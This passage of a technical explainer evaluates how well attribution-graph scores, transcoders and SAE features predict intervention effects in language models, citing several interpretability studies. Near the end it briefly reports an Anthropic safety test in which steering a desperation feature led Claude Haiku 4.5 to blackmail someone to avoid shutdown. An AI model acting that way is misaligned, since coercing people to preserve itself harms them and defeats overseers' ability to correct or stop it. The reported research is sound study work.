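Ameisen and colleagues mostly use constrained patching. Iterative patching encodes and decodes the stream again at every layer, so errors build up. It also lets everything respond, which makes it less suited to testing one particular edge.

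### Edges that are almost certain to pass

The second row of the table is a poor test of the graph, because with attention frozen the result has to match the direct edge. Ameisen and colleagues add that even with other ranges, such experiments are nearly guaranteed to confirm direct edges. Suppose a graph has A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the score of a word. If a researcher inhibits A, B is nearly certain to fall, so only the later changes, in C and in the word's score, can show that the graph is wrong.

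The experiment on the acronym prompt shows how to test such a knock-on effect. According to the graph, the "Analytics" features support the answer "DAG" mostly through features for saying an A in the right place, saying "DA" and saying "DAG". These are all in layer 13 or later. If that is right, inhibiting an "Analytics" feature should have its full effect as long as the range ends before layer 13. Extending the range further stops more of these features from responding, so the effect should shrink.

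The researchers started the range at layer 1 and tried different end layers. Inhibiting the features was most effective when the range ended before the layers with the acronym features. This is evidence for mediation, because the direct edges alone don't predict that the effect would shrink when late MLPs can't respond. However, it locates the mediation only by layer. Any other response in the MLPs from layer 13 onward would produce the same decline, whether or not it comes from a feature in the graph. The experiment also steered the features negatively by a factor of 10, which is a far larger change than removing them.

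Experiments on groups of features give further, though fairly coarse, support. When the researchers reversed the sign of the "Group" features on the same prompt, the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%, and the model gave higher probabilities to other acronyms containing "DA". One would expect this result if the model had lost only the information about the last letter.

On "36+59=", inhibiting the features for the final digit of either number weakened the features that handle final digits and left those that handle rough size mostly intact, again as the graph predicted. The graph predicted the answers less well. When the features for the 6 were inhibited, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, as if it had added the final digit 9 to itself. The same pattern would give 92 when the features for the 9 were inhibited, but the model answered 91.

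Even the strength of an effect was hard to predict. Reversing the "say A" group on the acronym prompt barely changed the output, and the researchers had to multiply the group by −5 to see an effect. This is partly because the group contains one feature, while the "say D" group contains six. Ameisen and colleagues call this kind of validation very coarse, since they usually change several features at once, check the direction of the effect and report the range of layers where it is largest.

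### Predicting the change in the output

For a more systematic test, they ablated every feature on each of 20 prompts. They measured how much each ablation changed the model's next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if no probability changes and grows as the probabilities before and after ablation differ more. They then tested how well each score predicted the divergence, and repeated this for different ranges of patched layers.

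The influence score on the output predicted the effect of ablation best, followed by the direct edge to the output and then the source's activation. We would expect this order if much of the model's computation takes several steps. For example, an "Analytics" feature that acts mainly through later acronym features has a small direct edge to the output, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

This is a good reason to prefer influence to direct edges when looking for features that matter to the output, but it doesn't show that influence predicts what a feature does to the answer. The test uses KL divergence, which is never negative, so a feature that makes "DAG" more likely can get the same value as one that makes it less likely. This measure suits influence, which has no sign, but it doesn't capture whether the sign of a direct edge is right.

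The researchers also took logarithms of both quantities before correlating them, so a score that is off by a constant factor has the same correlation as one that isn't. The correlation mainly measures how well a score distinguishes large effects from tiny ones, which is enough for pruning a graph.

### Predicting the change in another feature

The second test is more relevant to the dispute about arrows because its targets are features. The researchers again used 20 prompts, ablating every feature in the graph and recording the activations of later features. They divided each change in activation by the target's normal activation and took the absolute value. They compared the results with the influence scores between the same pairs of features.

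The average Spearman correlation was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. As a rough guide, if the data are bell-shaped, 0.72 means that of two pairs of features, the one with the larger influence score also has the larger ablation effect about three times out of four. The researchers also plotted three of the prompts and found few pairs with a large influence but no effect, or a large effect but little influence.

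This is a good result for a score that takes one matrix calculation. It is also some evidence that the model does not routinely compensate for interventions and cancel the effects that the graph predicts, though the result is less conclusive than it seems.

First, the researchers report only influence for pairs of features, though for the output they compared it with direct edges and activation. Direct edges might have predicted the results for pairs worse than influence did, or just as well.

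Direct edges might have done well because of the patching range, which began at the source's layer and ended two layers later. The researchers call this choice arbitrary. For a target up to three layers after the source, no MLP could respond before the target read the stream, so the ablation measured the direct contribution, which is nearly guaranteed to match the edge. For more distant targets, the MLPs could respond, so the result was closer to a total contribution. The 0.72 combines the easy, nearby targets with the harder, distant ones, so a breakdown by distance would be more informative.

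The calculation also leaves out any feature that was off in the normal run, because it would have to divide by an activation of zero. It therefore misses the features that the source keeps off, for which a sign matters most.

Dropping the signs is the most serious limitation for the question of direct and total contributions. In this invented example, three sources act on one target:

| Source | Direct edge | Influence score | Fall in the target when the source is removed |
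|---|---|---|---|
| P | +3 | 0.5 | +5 |
| Q | +2 | 0.3 | −3 |
| R | +1 | 0.1 | +1 |

If we ignore the signs, both scores rank the sources in the correct order (P, Q, R), so each has a Spearman correlation of 1 with the effects. With the signs included, Q should rank last, and the direct edge's correlation falls to 0.5. The direct edge has the wrong sign for Q, but the published test would count this as a success.

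These figures all come from one group's test of its own method, mostly on an in-house research model. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since collaborated on replicating and extending attribution graphs, which Neuronpedia hosts. Their work broadens the evidence for the method in general, but it isn't fully independent because Anthropic took part.

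### Errors that grow with distance

Influence scores and direct edges both describe the replacement model, in which transcoder features and constant error terms replace the MLPs. After an intervention, the error terms stay fixed while the real MLPs recompute their entire output, so the replacement model and the original network can behave differently.

To measure this drift, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models at a single token and compared the results at every later layer. They tried three kinds of change: altering an upstream feature, adding a feature's encoder vector to the stream, and adding a random direction. They consider the first the most realistic, because random directions may hardly affect the model and the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder vectors.

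One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. (In a more detailed breakdown for the largest transcoder, the similarity was 60 to 80%.) If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times their squared length, which matches the measured error. So after one layer the replacement model seems to get the size of the response about right, but its direction is off by about 37 degrees.

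After that the agreement gets worse. The direction drifts gradually, but the error in size becomes what the researchers call "catastrophically detrimental". They suspect this happens because the replacement model keeps the normalization factors fixed. The original model rescales the stream before each layer reads it, which limits the growth of a change.

Adding more features doesn't solve the problem. The largest CLTs were slightly worse than smaller ones at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect, and clearly worse at predicting its size. Per-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarity as CLTs. Their squared error was lower than that of CLTs after one layer, but in the largest transcoders it then grew slightly faster.

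The strength of a mediated path depends on how well the replacement model predicts the MLPs' response to a change. A direct edge doesn't depend on this, because its definition stops the MLPs from responding. For example, if a path runs through features in layers 1, 5, 9 and 13, its strength is right only if the replacement model correctly predicts how layers 5 and 9 respond and what the layers between them do. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that they can predict effects a few layers later reasonably well, but effects many layers later much less well. The sign of a long path is probably more reliable than its size, because the replacement model predicts the direction of a change better than its size, but the sign is easy to get wrong if several paths nearly cancel.

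Even these figures may overstate how closely the two models agree under full interventions. The comparison froze attention patterns in both models, so it excludes any disagreement that arises when heads attend to different tokens.

The group experiments worked so well even though the replacement model drifts this quickly because they tested only whether large groups of features rose or fell, after a strong push and at the most favorable range of layers. A model can predict these group changes correctly and still be wrong about most individual pairs.

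### The same feature on different prompts

Each prediction so far has been about the same prompt the score came from. People who steer models usually find a feature on a few prompts and expect it to do the same thing on others.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested how far this holds. They used Gemma-2-2B and three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each, placed on the residual stream after layer 12. For every prompt on which a feature was active, they ran the model once with the SAE's reconstruction of the stream and once with the same reconstruction minus the feature. The feature's effect on that prompt is the difference in the model's output scores between the two runs. Because the later layers could respond to the change, this effect is a total contribution to the output, with the opposite sign to the convention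 used so far.

To see whether a feature's effects agree, they compute the average cosine similarity between every two of them. For effects $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n$ on $n$ prompts, this is

$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_k).$$

$C$ is 1 if removing the feature always changes the scores in the same direction, and 1/3 if two effects point in the same direction and a third is at right angles to both. $C$ can also be low when the effects follow a simpler pattern, such as all lying on one line but pointing in opposite directions on different prompts. Hoang and colleagues test for this and several other patterns separately.

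In this experiment, removing a feature always subtracts the same decoder vector, multiplied by the feature's activation, from the residual stream. If only the direct path to the output mattered, the output scores would change in nearly the same direction every time, apart from the effect of the final rescaling. Any other variation in direction must come from how later layers respond.

Few features had effects that pointed in a consistent direction, whichever type of SAE the researchers used. A feature's direct effect on the output therefore poorly predicts what removing it does across prompts, at least for features about halfway through this model.

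The amount of variation depended on the feature's role. Hoang and colleagues call a feature value-like if it carries fixed information, such as which country a city is in, and pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one of their copying tasks, the prompt includes a string of random words followed by "enlarged", and the model has to answer "enlarged" when the string appears again. They counted a feature as pointer-like if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and equally reliable across the task's prompt templates. Only 4 to 78 features per task met both criteria. The effects of pointer-like features mostly scattered, while those of value-like features more often stayed within a few directions, though seldom just one.

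Pointer-like features can be important despite the scatter. Removing nine of them from one type of SAE cut the model's accuracy on a labeling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Their effects can also be predictable. A feature that helps to copy a word will support "enlarged" on one prompt and "chair" on another. These are different directions in the output, but the effect is the same if we measure support for the word to be copied.

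The scores on arrows between features probably also vary from prompt to prompt. A copying feature may have a large total contribution to a "say enlarged" feature on one prompt and none on the next, so the score from one prompt is weak evidence about that pair in general. But Hoang and colleagues measured only effects on the output, so their results don't show how consistent the effects on intermediate features are.

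### Looking one link further

If a feature's direct effect on the output is a poor predictor of the result of an intervention, its connections to later features may be a better one. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic describes a small test of this idea and asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

The motivating example has two CLT features that both seem to stand for "green". They respond to similar text, and the words they promote directly are nearly all about green. On a prompt that asks for the color of grass, inhibiting the first feature has no effect, while inhibiting the second changes the answer to "Red". The effects differ because the first feeds into features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes, while the second feeds into features for naming colors, including one for saying "green". When the researchers asked for the hex value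 of green instead, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, inhibiting one feature changed the model's answer to a prompt and inhibiting the others didn't. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the effective one, and varied the information they gave it. The score is 0 if the effective feature always comes first and 1 if it always comes last. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

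| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| The same text, plus its main downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The words that a feature directly promotes reflect its direct effect on the output, but they hardly helped predict the result of an intervention. The downstream features helped more. The researchers found these features with TWERA, the virtual weight corrected for how often two features are active together, which also measures direct connections, but to other features. Direct contributions thus seem more useful for predicting the result of an intervention when they show the next step of a path than when they are taken as the whole effect.

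The improvement is modest. With four candidates, a score of 0.355 means the right feature ranks 2.1 on average, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The sample of ten groups is also small, and the researchers chose groups whose members have similar standard descriptions, so those descriptions were bound to do badly. TWERA can also miss inhibitory connections, which might matter for a test based on steering.

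Anthropic also reports a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. The model normally refused. Of several features related to desperation, only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Strengthening that feature led the model to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not.

### The missing comparison

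None of these studies compares signed direct, mediated and total scores on the same pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues test only influence on feature pairs, and they drop the signs. They do check signs in their group experiments, but only for groups they assembled by hand. Hoang and colleagues keep the direction of each effect but look only at the output.

Such a comparison would need little that is new, because attribution graphs already contain signed edges and ablations give signed changes. It would be easiest with per-layer transcoders, where each feature writes to a single layer. Removing a feature and letting everything later respond then gives its total contribution, without having to choose a patching range. One run per source feature would give the change in every later feature's pre-activation, including features that were off.

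For each pair, the researcher could then compare the measured change with three signed predictions: the direct edge, the gradient estimate of the mediated part, and their sum. The influence score has no sign, so it could be compared only with the size of the change. The most useful results would be how often each prediction has the right sign and how large its error is, grouped by the number of layers between source and target. Pairs whose direct and mediated parts have opposite signs should have a separate table, because a method can do well on average and still fail on nearly all of them. Repeating the runs with attention patterns free to change would show how much of the remaining error comes from freezing them.
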